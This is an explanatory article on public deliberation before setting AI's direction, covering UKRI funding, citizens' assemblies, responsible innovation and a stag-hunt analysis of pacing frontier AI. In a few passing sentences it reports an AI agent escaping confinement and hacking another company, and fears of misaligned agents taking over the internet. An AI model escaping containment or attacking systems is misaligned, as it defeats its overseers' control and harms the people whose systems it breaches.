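# Deliberating on desired outcomes and risks before setting the direction of AI

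## What it means to deliberate before setting a direction

Anyone who builds, funds or regulates artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide which capabilities, uses and safeguards to support. Deliberating first means that people discuss which futures they want AI to help bring about and which harms they fear, and that those in charge let the result shape their choice. Participants may be experts, a laboratory's own staff or ordinary residents. The idea comes partly from deliberative democracy, a school of political thought which holds that public decisions should be based on citizens reasoning together. It also draws on technology assessment, the study of a technology's possible effects on society while its design can still change.

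Such a discussion draws on descriptions of desired outcomes and on risk catalogues. A desired outcome is a future state that participants want AI to help bring about, such as hospitals finding most cancers early enough to treat them. A risk catalogue is an organised list of possible harms, sometimes rated by likelihood and severity.

### Splitting a research budget

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public funder of research, has £38.6 billion to spend over the four financial years to 2030. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £1,584 million for AI. Most of this, £1,133 million, falls under strategic government priorities, where annual AI funding rises from £143 million in the first year to £397 million in the last. UKRI's AI strategy names six areas for action: the technology and its foundations, AI in research, skills, adoption by business and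 public services, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. The strategy does not divide the money among them. UKRI will finish its investment plans during 2026–27, according to its delivery plan, after "targeted consultation" with the research sector, industry and finance.

If the programme's directors divide the funding without deliberating first, they will probably look at which proposals they have, where British research groups are strong, and which firms will add their own money, since UKRI wants an average of £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money. They will address risks late, through conditions on grants.

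Now suppose the directors first bring together a group of people to hear from doctors, engineers and firms. The group ranks faster diagnosis in the National Health Service (NHS) above a larger domestic AI industry, and its greatest fear is that hospitals will rely on tools that nobody has tested on local patients. The directors then have a reason to pay for clinical trials and test data from the start, and to spend less on general support for start-ups. A different group might put growth first, and the directors would then divide the money differently. In both cases the criteria exist before the proposals do, and outsiders can check the spending against those criteria.

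The University of Cambridge has tried something like this on a small scale. *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026), from the university's AI programme, ai@cam, describes a dialogue with almost 100 Cambridgeshire residents between November 2025 and May 2026. The residents discussed their hopes and concerns and worked out principles for AI in local government. Some months later they met again to examine six research projects in areas such as planning, housing, fly-tipping and social care. They were more impressed by public value than by technical sophistication, and they kept asking which problem each project would solve. The projects already had funding by then, so the residents could steer the work but did not choose it. The claim that their discussions "informed" the projects comes from the organisers themselves.

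### How deliberation differs from its neighbours

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people learn about an issue, exchange reasons and may change their minds before giving a judgement. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* quotes a looser definition, which requires only "mutual communication" in which people weigh preferences, values and interests on a matter of common concern. In its toolbox on deliberation, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also requires participants to weigh evidence and look for common ground. This separates deliberation from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions. The OECD also distinguishes it from dialogue, which aims at understanding without reaching a decision.

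Usage varies, though. Sciencewise, the British government's programme for involving the public in science policy, calls its events "public dialogues". But Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, describes them as deliberative and insists that they have a clear link to a policy decision.

Opinion polls capture what people think before they deliberate. In a survey of 8,000 UK adults reported in *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), from the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), the top three priorities were the NHS, the cost of living and the economy. This gives UKRI's directors a reason to take health seriously, but it doesn't show whether they should pay for diagnostic tools, staff training or safety tests, or what the respondents would give up in return. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that polls usually cover few judgements, leave no room for discussion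 and depend on the wording of the questions. John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, adds that views of a new technology can shift quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind those views are more stable. In *Innovative citizen participation*, the OECD describes the contrast between polling and deliberation as one between public opinion and public judgement.

In a public consultation, officials publish a question or a draft and invite comments. Respondents select themselves and need not listen to one another. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such calls on AI, which drew 326 comments in the United States, 510 in Australia and 73 in Colombia. They write that people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders. Their figures fit that description well in Colombia, where 42 of the 73 responses came from academia and only one was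 categorised as coming from an individual. The figures fit less well in the United States, where individuals sent 74 per cent of the comments, a third of them anonymously. Aaronson and Moreno did not find a constructive dialogue between officials and respondents in any of the three countries.

Public deliberation is about what ought to be done, according to a 2012 definition by Blacksher and colleagues that is reproduced in the DECIDERS project's *Public deliberation*. A good forecast of what will probably happen can inform deliberation but cannot settle it. People can agree that AI will probably displace many clerical jobs and still disagree about whether to resist the change, pay for retraining or welcome it.

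Lobbyists know what they want before they meet the government. There is nothing improper about this, but their job is to persuade the government, and nobody expects them to change their own minds. For example, techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, used its submission for the autumn 2026 Budget to ask for more money for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. The institute got another £120 million, which techUK calls "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

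### Direction, pace and the people who set them

The direction of progress means which AI capabilities, uses and safeguards receive money, talent and permission, while pace means how fast the work goes. Of the more than £700 million for AI in the same British Budget, techUK counts over £415 million for security, £140 million for domestic AI capability and a little over £120 million for spreading AI across regions and public services. Ministers could have changed the direction without changing the total or the timetable by swapping the sums for security and for spreading AI, or changed only the pace by delaying every project by six months.

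Direction and speed are hard to separate in practice, because when money moves from one field to another, the first usually slows down and the second speeds up. The distinction still matters in a deliberation, because participants who consider only whether AI should go faster or slower cannot ask for a different kind of AI.

Several groups set the direction of AI, and few of them are elected. Laboratories choose which systems to train and release. Investors decide what gets built at scale, often with far larger sums than governments have. In Canada, the government launched its national AI strategy with C$2.7 billion, while one planned data-centre hub in Saskatchewan represents C$52.5 billion of private capital (Gowling WLG, *Investing In Intelligence*, 2026).

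Public funders choose among fields and purposes. The Canadian government is putting up to C$1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian AI company. It is also putting C$150 million into LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI, alongside €100 million from Germany. In the United States, Rozen (2026) reports in *Feds commit $5B to AI-powered research for construction* that fifteen federal agencies will spend $5 billion on AI for science, with aims ranging from finding the causes of chronic disease to developing longer-lasting building materials. In a report from the same week, the White House demands that federal support for science be "politically accountable", and Rozen notes that the accompanying reforms would give the administration more control over the money. That kind of accountability comes through an elected president and does not require anyone to deliberate first.

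Legislators help set the direction of AI by deciding what to allow. Texas, in one of Nelson's examples, prohibits developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes. Buyers also influence the direction, especially large public ones. In the British package, £80 million will go to paying companies to develop solutions to problems that the government picks.

Each of these actors has a limited time to choose. A laboratory can still change course cheaply before it commits computing power to a training run, and an investor can do so before signing. A 1946 law requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the final rule takes effect. A funder's opportunity usually comes between announcing total funding and issuing the first calls for proposals, which is roughly where UKRI's AI programme has been during 2026. Weeks considers public dialogue particularly valuable at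 the edge of research, where no ethical or legal limits exist yet. Governments have often waited longer. Nelson observes that they turned to regulation and standards for cars, pharmaceuticals and plastics only after severe harm had appeared.

### Why neither a list of harms nor a vision is enough

A funder can use a catalogue of AI risks to reject a project or attach conditions to it. OECD's *AI Futures* names bias, surveillance, job displacement and mass manipulation among the possible harms, and researchers at MIT keep a far longer repository. But if several proposals pass, such as a tool that spots dementia early, a system that helps farmers use less pesticide, and cheap computing for start-ups, the catalogue gives no reason to prefer any of them. A funder who applied it strictly would even have reason to fund none, since a programme that builds nothing causes none of the listed harms.

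The argument applies less to an agency whose whole task is safety, because a catalogue of dangers rated by likelihood and severity helps it decide which to work on first. Even so, someone has to judge which losses would be worst, and that depends on what people value and want to keep. Agreement on a harm can also settle very little about what to do. Nelson cites the one-sentence statement in which prominent computer scientists and company heads called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. People who sign it can still favour quite different research programmes.

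Visions fail in the opposite way, by allowing too many choices. UKRI's vision is of a country that uses AI to drive economic growth, improve lives and tackle major global and societal challenges. All six of its priority areas fit that description, as would almost any division of the money among them. Broad values have the same problem. Nelson reports a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90 per cent supported physical safety and over 80 per cent supported privacy. These two values conflict when a police force proposes using AI to watch the streets. Nelson is still fairly hopeful, concluding from the survey that near-consensus on values gives people a place to start, provided that they then work out together what those values require in a given case.

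To choose a direction, a group needs outcomes specific enough that some options serve them better than others. It also needs to know how each option could go wrong, and how to rank outcomes and safeguards when they compete for the same money. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers argue that the economic gains from AI will come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats, and they use this to justify spending on security. The argument has the right form because it states an aim and then a danger to that aim, though the public may not rank the aims as ministers do.

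### Mini-publics and what can follow from them

To involve the public in deliberation, organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group that deliberates on behalf of the population. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, trace the form to the 1970s, when Peter Dienel ran "planning cells" in Germany and Ned Crosby ran citizens' juries in the United States. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made mini-publics a permanent part of city government.

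Most organisers select members by lot, in two stages that the OECD calls a civic lottery. They send invitations to a very large random sample, then draw lots among the volunteers to form a group that broadly resembles the population. They do this to avoid both an open call, which attracts people who already care about the subject, and a hand-picked panel. The second draw can correct for traits that organisers record, such as age or region, but not fully for willingness to take part, since everyone in the pool has volunteered.

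Almost all mini-publics only advise. What they can bring about is therefore an open question, and Jacquet and Van der Does reviewed 131 academic publications from before 2019 to see how researchers had answered it. They found three kinds of consequence:

- **Congruence with decisions.** The content of a policy agrees with the recommendations. Of the 131 publications, 105 deal with this. One of them credits a mini-public with contributing to the Japanese government's phase-out of nuclear power.
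- **Consideration in policymaking.** Politicians, officials, journalists or campaigners take notice of the mini-public, whatever they decide in the end. This is the subject of 128 publications. In Alberta, a citizens' panel on energy and climate got almost no press, yet the local council and its staff went through its recommendations carefully. An Austrian panel had no such luck: its report went to parliament, and nobody mentioned it again.
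- **Structural change.** The rules or habits of policymaking in a field shift. Only 16 publications look at this. Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people led to no clear change of policy, but health officials became more favourable to public deliberation and wrote standard procedures for it. The researchers who established this interviewed those involved a decade later.

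The counts overlap and include studies in which researchers looked for a consequence and found none, so they don't measure how often mini-publics succeed. They show that researchers have mostly studied what happens soon after the event.

### Match and influence

Congruence, meaning that a decision agrees with a recommendation from the deliberation, is the easiest consequence to observe and the easiest to misread. Agreement does not show that the deliberation influenced the decision, because the decision might have been the same without it.

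A deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy, which surveyed a random sample of people before and after they deliberated, shows that policies can match participants' recommendations without being caused by them. The policies that followed reflected what the participants had recommended. But in a 2015 study summarised by Jacquet and Van der Does, Genevieve Fuji Johnson found that the decision had come out of bargaining among politicians and stakeholders, and that the poll had made very little difference. It is similarly unclear how much influence techUK had on its "win", since ministers may have wanted a larger AI Security Institute anyway.

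An assembly can also influence a decision that doesn't match its recommendations. If a minister drops an option because the assembly liked it least, then adopts a compromise that nobody had recommended, the assembly has still changed the outcome. Evidence that an official considered a report doesn't prove that it influenced her, since she can read it closely and then do what she had already planned.

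Jacquet and Van der Does recommend process tracing to tell the cases apart. The researcher sets out each step by which the deliberation could have altered the decision, works out what trace that step should have left, and looks for it. If officials rewrote a draft after the report arrived and recorded in a minute that the report was the reason, that would be evidence of influence. Influence would be less likely if the plan was already complete before the participants first met.

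## The arguments for and against deliberating first

The case for deliberating before setting a direction has four premises: AI can develop in more than one direction, early choices become hard to reverse, the people who make those choices do not share everyone's values or knowledge, and deliberation can make the choice better, or at least more legitimate. Critics have attacked all four, and anyone who rejects even one has a reason not to deliberate first.

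### Whether AI has more than one possible direction

In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009), Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, argued that innovation can usually take several feasible routes. Money, skills and standards gather around whichever route gets ahead, and the others may be abandoned even if they were no worse. Most nuclear power stations, for example, use a type of reactor that the US Navy first developed for submarines. Politicians often talk about innovation as a race along a single track, which Stirling thought limits debate to how fast to go, who is ahead and how much risk to accept. It also makes anyone who objects to one technology seem opposed to technology in general. He therefore wanted people to ask which way a technology should go, who would gain and lose, and how many alternatives to maintain.

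AI companies already take different approaches. American laboratories lead in the most capable systems, while Chinese developers have filled the market for cheaper models. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, and American models' share of its traffic fell from about 70 per cent to closer to 30 per cent in a year, according to its figures in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. OpenAI has also publicly rejected one possible outcome, full automation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

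Developers of general-purpose models have less choice than Stirling's argument suggests. A model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at breaking into it, so a laboratory cannot easily develop one ability without the other. The laboratory can still decide who gets the model, what the model may do and how much to test it before release.

Many people in the AI industry would say that competition leaves nobody free to choose. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who share his fears but have come to accept the race as a given, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

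This objection is serious at the frontier and much weaker elsewhere. A laboratory that stops improving its models may lose customers and staff within months, but UKRI loses nothing to a rival if it spends more on hospital trials and less on start-ups. Even at the frontier, the pressure isn't absolute. OpenAI stopped training one of its models after an agent escaped confinement and hacked another AI company, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. And the employees who complain of the pressure want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a deliberate pace possible.

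### Whether anyone can know enough in time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy researcher David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industry and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

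In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now finds current models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong, but he fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, there is only a very short period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily.

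Critics can use the dilemma against early deliberation, arguing that if nobody can foresee AI's effects, a group that discusses them in advance is only guessing. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting, so he proposed keeping the ability to change a technology even after it has spread, by preferring options whose errors show up quickly and are easy to fix. A group advising UKRI could do this without predicting AI's effects. For example, it might prefer several diagnostic tools, on contracts that hospitals can leave, to one national system that every hospital has to build around.

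Sometimes people foresee a harm, but those making the decision give the warning too little weight. In 1925, soon after American companies began adding lead to petrol, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Sales went ahead, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Early discussion can help in such cases by giving a lone critic a hearing, although an American conference on lead in 1925 didn't stop the sales.

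Later scholars have tried to develop practical methods for dealing with Collingridge's problem. David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), describes a capacity spread across society to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It combines foresight, public engagement and collaboration between social scientists and laboratory researchers. By foresight he means considering several plausible futures rather than predicting one.

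The best-known framework is responsible innovation, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They define it as taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present, and they divide it into four parts:

- **Anticipation** means asking "what if" questions about effects, including unintended ones. UKRI's directors might ask what happens to a hospital's junior radiologists once software reads most of the scans.
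- **Inclusion** means bringing in people beyond the usual experts and interest groups, such as patients and night-shift staff.
- **Reflexivity** means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and commitments. The directors may have assumed that slow diagnosis is the main problem because AI can speed it up, when patients in fact wait longer for treatment.
- **Responsiveness** means changing course in the light of all this. If the money can't move, the rest produces only reports.

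The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, now part of UKRI, adopted a version of this framework in 2013 under the headings anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

Deliberating first takes time, and delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

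How much the time spent deliberating matters depends on the decision. ai@cam's dialogue in Cambridgeshire ran for about six months. A funder with a four-year budget can spare that, particularly if it deliberates while preparing its calls for proposals, but six months is a very long time for a laboratory that expects dangerous capabilities within a year. One solution is to deliberate before a decision becomes urgent. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on how officials respond to an emergency. Deliberation could also lead to calls for faster work, since a group that accepted Pachocki's argument could ask for defensive systems sooner.

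### Whose aims and whose fears

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI in a direction that benefits society. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. The signatories know a great deal about labour markets, but that doesn't tell them which parts of a job people would gladly hand over, or what patients would give up for a faster diagnosis. The same complaint applies between countries, since institutions designed in Washington and allied forums would leave everyone else "managing the consequences", according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide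 How to Govern AI*.

A company might reply that it already knows what people want because they use its products. According to Landemore, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But usage figures cover only existing products, so they don't measure interest in a tool that nobody has built. They also leave out people who are affected by a product without using it, such as a translator who loses work to a chatbot.

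Asking the public doesn't guarantee an agreed answer, because people have different goals. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, but few agree on what to tackle first or whom to trust with it. Landemore believes that good information and discussion can resolve most disputes, even moral ones such as euthanasia. In a debate with her, recorded in Wisdom of Crowds' *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, the writer Osita Nwanevu replied that many of the deepest conflicts are about values, not facts. He argued that expert testimony can't settle whether the state should have the power to execute someone.

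Nwanevu is probably right about the death penalty, but many decisions about AI don't require people to agree on ultimate values. Someone who wants a richer country and someone who wants a fairer one can both support testing medical software on local patients. When people can't agree, deliberation can at least show what they disagree about. Landemore wants a global consultation to report its results by region. She expects Western participants to put more weight on individual privacy, and participants in Africa and India to put more on development and national control of data. A funder would still have to decide, but it could do so knowing who would object and why.

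A deeper difficulty is that people's visions of the future determine what they count as a risk. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim showed this for nuclear power in *Containing the Atom* (2009). In the United States, the government presented itself as the regulator of a technology that might run out of control. In South Korea, nuclear power stood for national development, and the danger was falling behind.

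People are split in the same way over AI. Landemore contrasts two widely read forecasts. *AI 2027* warns of a race to superintelligence that ends with humans losing control, while *Europe 2031* warns that Europe will become economically irrelevant. A slowdown reduces the first danger and may well increase the second. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised another concern, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reports. Organisers who give participants a risk catalogue drawn up by people who share one of these visions settle much of the argument beforehand.

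Organisers can reduce the problem by presenting several visions and letting participants suggest other possible harms. Landemore would begin by asking people what, "if anything", they want AI to do for them, which at least lets them say they want nothing. But no briefing is neutral, and someone has to decide which visions to include.

### Whether discussion improves the decision

In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), Stirling separated three reasons for supporting public participation. Some supporters hold that people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. Others expect better decisions, because participants know things that officials don't. A third group wants participation to win trust for whatever the sponsor plans to do. Rose gives this third reason when he writes that public involvement will ease anxiety about AI and boost its adoption.

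Trust has practical value. The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. But earlier deliberation might only have produced the same refusals sooner. That would have saved developers money without increasing support for data centres, so a sponsor who wanted acceptance would have considered it a failure.

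Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, doubted that deliberation gives everyone a fair hearing. In *Against Deliberation* (1997) she drew on studies of American juries, in which men talked more than women and jurors with more education and better jobs had more influence. Equal speaking time would not solve this, she argued, because listeners take some people less seriously whatever they say. Deliberation also rewards a calm, general and reasoned way of speaking, which some people have had far more chance to practise. And a group that looks for common ground may press a minority to drop its complaint. Sanders preferred testimony, in which people describe their own situation in their own way, without having to turn it into a proposal everyone can share.

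Her criticism is strong, but the inequality she described is not inevitable in discussion. In experiments with small groups for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found a substantial gap between men and women in how much they spoke and how much authority they had. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously and when groups with many women decided by majority. So organisers can correct some inequalities through the rules they choose. Differences in eloquence or confidence, which nobody records when selecting participants by lot, are harder to correct. The alternatives to deliberation are also unequal. Written consultations favour people who write well and know about them, and lobbying favours people who can pay for it.

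The sponsor can also shape the result by how it frames the question. If UKRI asked how the NHS should use AI, participants could not easily answer that the money should go to nurses instead. Stirling warned that a participatory exercise can narrow a debate just as much as an expert committee. He proposed that participants report which options look best under which assumptions, rather than make a single recommendation. Officials would then find it harder to present their own choice as the public's, though they could more easily pick the assumptions that suit them.

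Sponsorship is a particular problem for Landemore's own plan. She wants AI companies to begin a global consultation through their chatbots, because nobody else can reach so many people quickly. She concedes that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey and found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. To limit the companies' influence, she would have several models debate one another, leaving a record of the positions they took and abandoned. People would then deliberate online. Later, national assemblies would feed into a global one, with the United Nations as its natural convener. These steps would reduce the companies' influence, but the companies would still write the opening questions and produce the first draft.

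Even a fair and well-run assembly may lack authority, since nobody elected its members and voters can't remove them. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation, accuses Landemore of trying to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". That criticism is aimed at her proposal to replace elected politicians, so it is much weaker against an assembly that only advises. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for research on AI and democracy to focus more on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour, and less on small groups that meet for a limited time. A hundred people may change their minds after four weekends of hearing evidence, but the millions who weren't there haven't heard it and may see no reason to follow them.

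### A citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Within hours Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. By pacing, Amodei means that companies take adequate time to make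 their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, and neither man proposed a halt.

Amodei said that one advantage of a slower pace is more time for public deliberation. Eleven days later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argued that deliberation could itself bring about the slower pace. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

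The heads of the laboratories can agree with one another and still not slow down, because American laboratories compete among themselves and the United States competes with China. The main argument in Washington against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins," so competition with China helps keep the race among American laboratories free of such rules.

Many people describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. All of them would rather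 have the stag, but a hunter will go after the hare if he doubts the others will stay. The stag stands for an AI frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

The following payoffs are invented to show how the game works. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to laboratory A and the second is its value to laboratory B.

| | B paces | B races |
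|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B, getting 4 rather than 3 if both pace and 2 rather than 0 if both race. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will pace. On average, A gets 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

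Trust becomes harder with more players. If any one of five rivals could spoil the slowdown, and each decided independently, A would have to be about 92 per cent sure that each would cooperate. This matters because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have resisted the call to slow down.

Landemore and Tang prefer assurance to coercion because they see the situation as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who fully trusts the other still gains by racing, so somebody has to change the payoffs, usually by punishing those who race. In a stag hunt, players who can see one another cooperating have no reason to stop, so no single world power needs to control all of frontier AI. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness all sides trust. Embedded evaluators could do part of the verifying, but the laboratories hire them and set the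 risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust their findings, and rival governments have even less. The assembly would provide the independence these evaluators lack.

If A's payoff in the table for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, A would do better by racing whatever B does, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Someone who considers that ruin unlikely will value the lead more highly. Amodei takes the danger very seriously but still doesn't rely on assurance alone. Eunews reports that he considers regulation of every American frontier company the most effective route and voluntary coordination a stopgap until laws are in place.

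The proposal is weakest where it depends on Washington and Beijing. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering. When Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies but not on slowing down. The political scientist Ian Bremmer likewise concludes in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that neither side is willing to slow. According to The Brussels Times, China is closing the gap in AI models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would cap its progress just as its advantages begin to matter. A government that thinks this way prefers the race even to a slowdown that everyone observes, so assurances that others will comply won't change its mind.

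The two governments also probably wouldn't trust the assembly. If organisers drew members in proportion to population, about one in six would come from China and one in twenty-five from the United States. American politicians would probably object to those numbers and ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely. Beijing might distrust an assembly that grew out of an essay by Amodei, an American executive who also calls for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Ordinary citizens could say how much risk is acceptable, but they couldn't tell whether a data centre was secretly training a new model. They would need evaluators to find out whether anyone was exceeding the acceptable risk, and those evaluators would need access that only governments and companies can give.

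Landemore's August essay addresses why anyone would heed a global assembly. She compares its result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments invoke and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. This could work on a middle-sized country, but it is much less of a threat to the two governments that matter most here, because the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). The Universal Declaration also took decades to gain influence, while Amodei is worried about the next year. Even national assemblies, which governments convene themselves, have a mixed record of changing policy.

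Leaving most countries out also has drawbacks. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments had joined the coalition, and that a system that excludes much of the world will have trouble with both verification and legitimacy. A global assembly could help with legitimacy, at least among countries that currently have no say.

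The United States and China have agreed on limits before when both feared the same thing. In November 2024 they accepted that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI, without an assembly and without ending their rivalry. Xi still says that AI must remain "always under human control". Both governments would be more likely to consider an assembly's request for one narrow limit of this kind, such as a ban on AI systems training their successors without human supervision, than a request to slow down.

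## Methods for turning desired futures and risks into a choice

Suppose UKRI's advisory group has told the directors that it wants faster diagnosis above all and fears untested tools. The directors don't yet know what to fund in the first year, or whether the plan would still make sense if AI developed much faster or slower than they expect.

Planners have several procedures for choosing a direction based on desired futures and risks. A group can start from a future it wants, as in backcasting and the Three Horizons exercise, or from what it can't predict, as in scenario building. It can also use role-play to explore how other people might respond to its plans.

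### Working back from a desired future

The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson coined the term "backcasting" in 1982. Forecasts of energy demand were mostly based on existing habits continuing, and he wanted planners to ask what it would take to change those habits. A group that backcasts chooses a date and describes the future it wants by then, in enough detail that someone could later check whether it had arrived. The group then works backward from that date, asking what would have to be in place before each step, until it reaches something a person could start this year.

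The UKRI group might picture hospitals in 2036 that find most cancers early enough to treat. By 2033 the hospitals would need reliable tools and enough staff to treat the extra patients. Trials in ordinary hospitals would have to finish by 2031, and they couldn't start without shared test data. So the first call for proposals should pay for data and trials. The group would also see that UKRI can't meet the need for staff, since it doesn't employ cancer doctors.

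*Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University that looked ahead to 2049. Participants wrote policies, such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertising, and marked on a timeline when each would have to take effect. The dates show which policies have to start early.

Every step in such a chain is a guess. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has about a one-in-three chance. A group should therefore ask which steps could fail without ruining the rest.

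People can also agree on the future they want and disagree about how to reach it, as happened at a workshop on openness in AI. Openness means how far developers let others inspect, use and change their models, data and code. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report that 75 people registered, just over half of them from universities. After a day of talks, mixed groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted in ten years and the part AI would play in it. They then worked back to the actions needed to get there, and finally listed the research those actions would need.

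The visions had a lot in common, including shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and respect for the environment, but some of the proposed actions conflicted. One group wrote that openness should be compulsory and also that systems should stay closed where this protects marginalised communities. Elsewhere, one proposal was to shield open developers from legal liability and another was to hold developers liable for foreseeable harms.

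The workshop's organisers didn't press for consensus, because they thought doing so would silence minority views. The workshop resulted in actions and research priorities under eight headings, along with four unresolved tensions. A ministry deciding whether to make companies release their models would learn from these results what the disagreement was about, but would still have to resolve it. Another group might have disagreed about other things. Most participants were based in the United States, and the researcher who led the analysis had also helped lead the workshop.

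The Three Horizons exercise gives more attention to what already exists. Bill Sharpe, a British futures researcher, set it out in *Three Horizons: The Patterning of Hope* (2013). Participants draw three curves on a chart with time along the bottom:

- **The first horizon** is the present way of doing things. It dominates today and declines as it stops suiting the world around it.
- **The second horizon** is the new ideas and ventures that compete during the change.
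- **The third horizon** is the future the participants want. It exists today only in a few places, and its curve rises later.

The group begins with what is failing in the present, then describes the future it wants and looks for places where parts of that future already exist. It sorts current innovations into those that lead towards the desired future and those that mainly keep the old system going. Lastly, it decides which parts of the present to keep. When sorting innovations in diagnosis, the group might find that software that reads scans faster only helps an overloaded hospital carry on as before, while a reliable test at a local pharmacy means that fewer people need the hospital. UKRI could use this sorting to compare proposals that all promise "better diagnosis".

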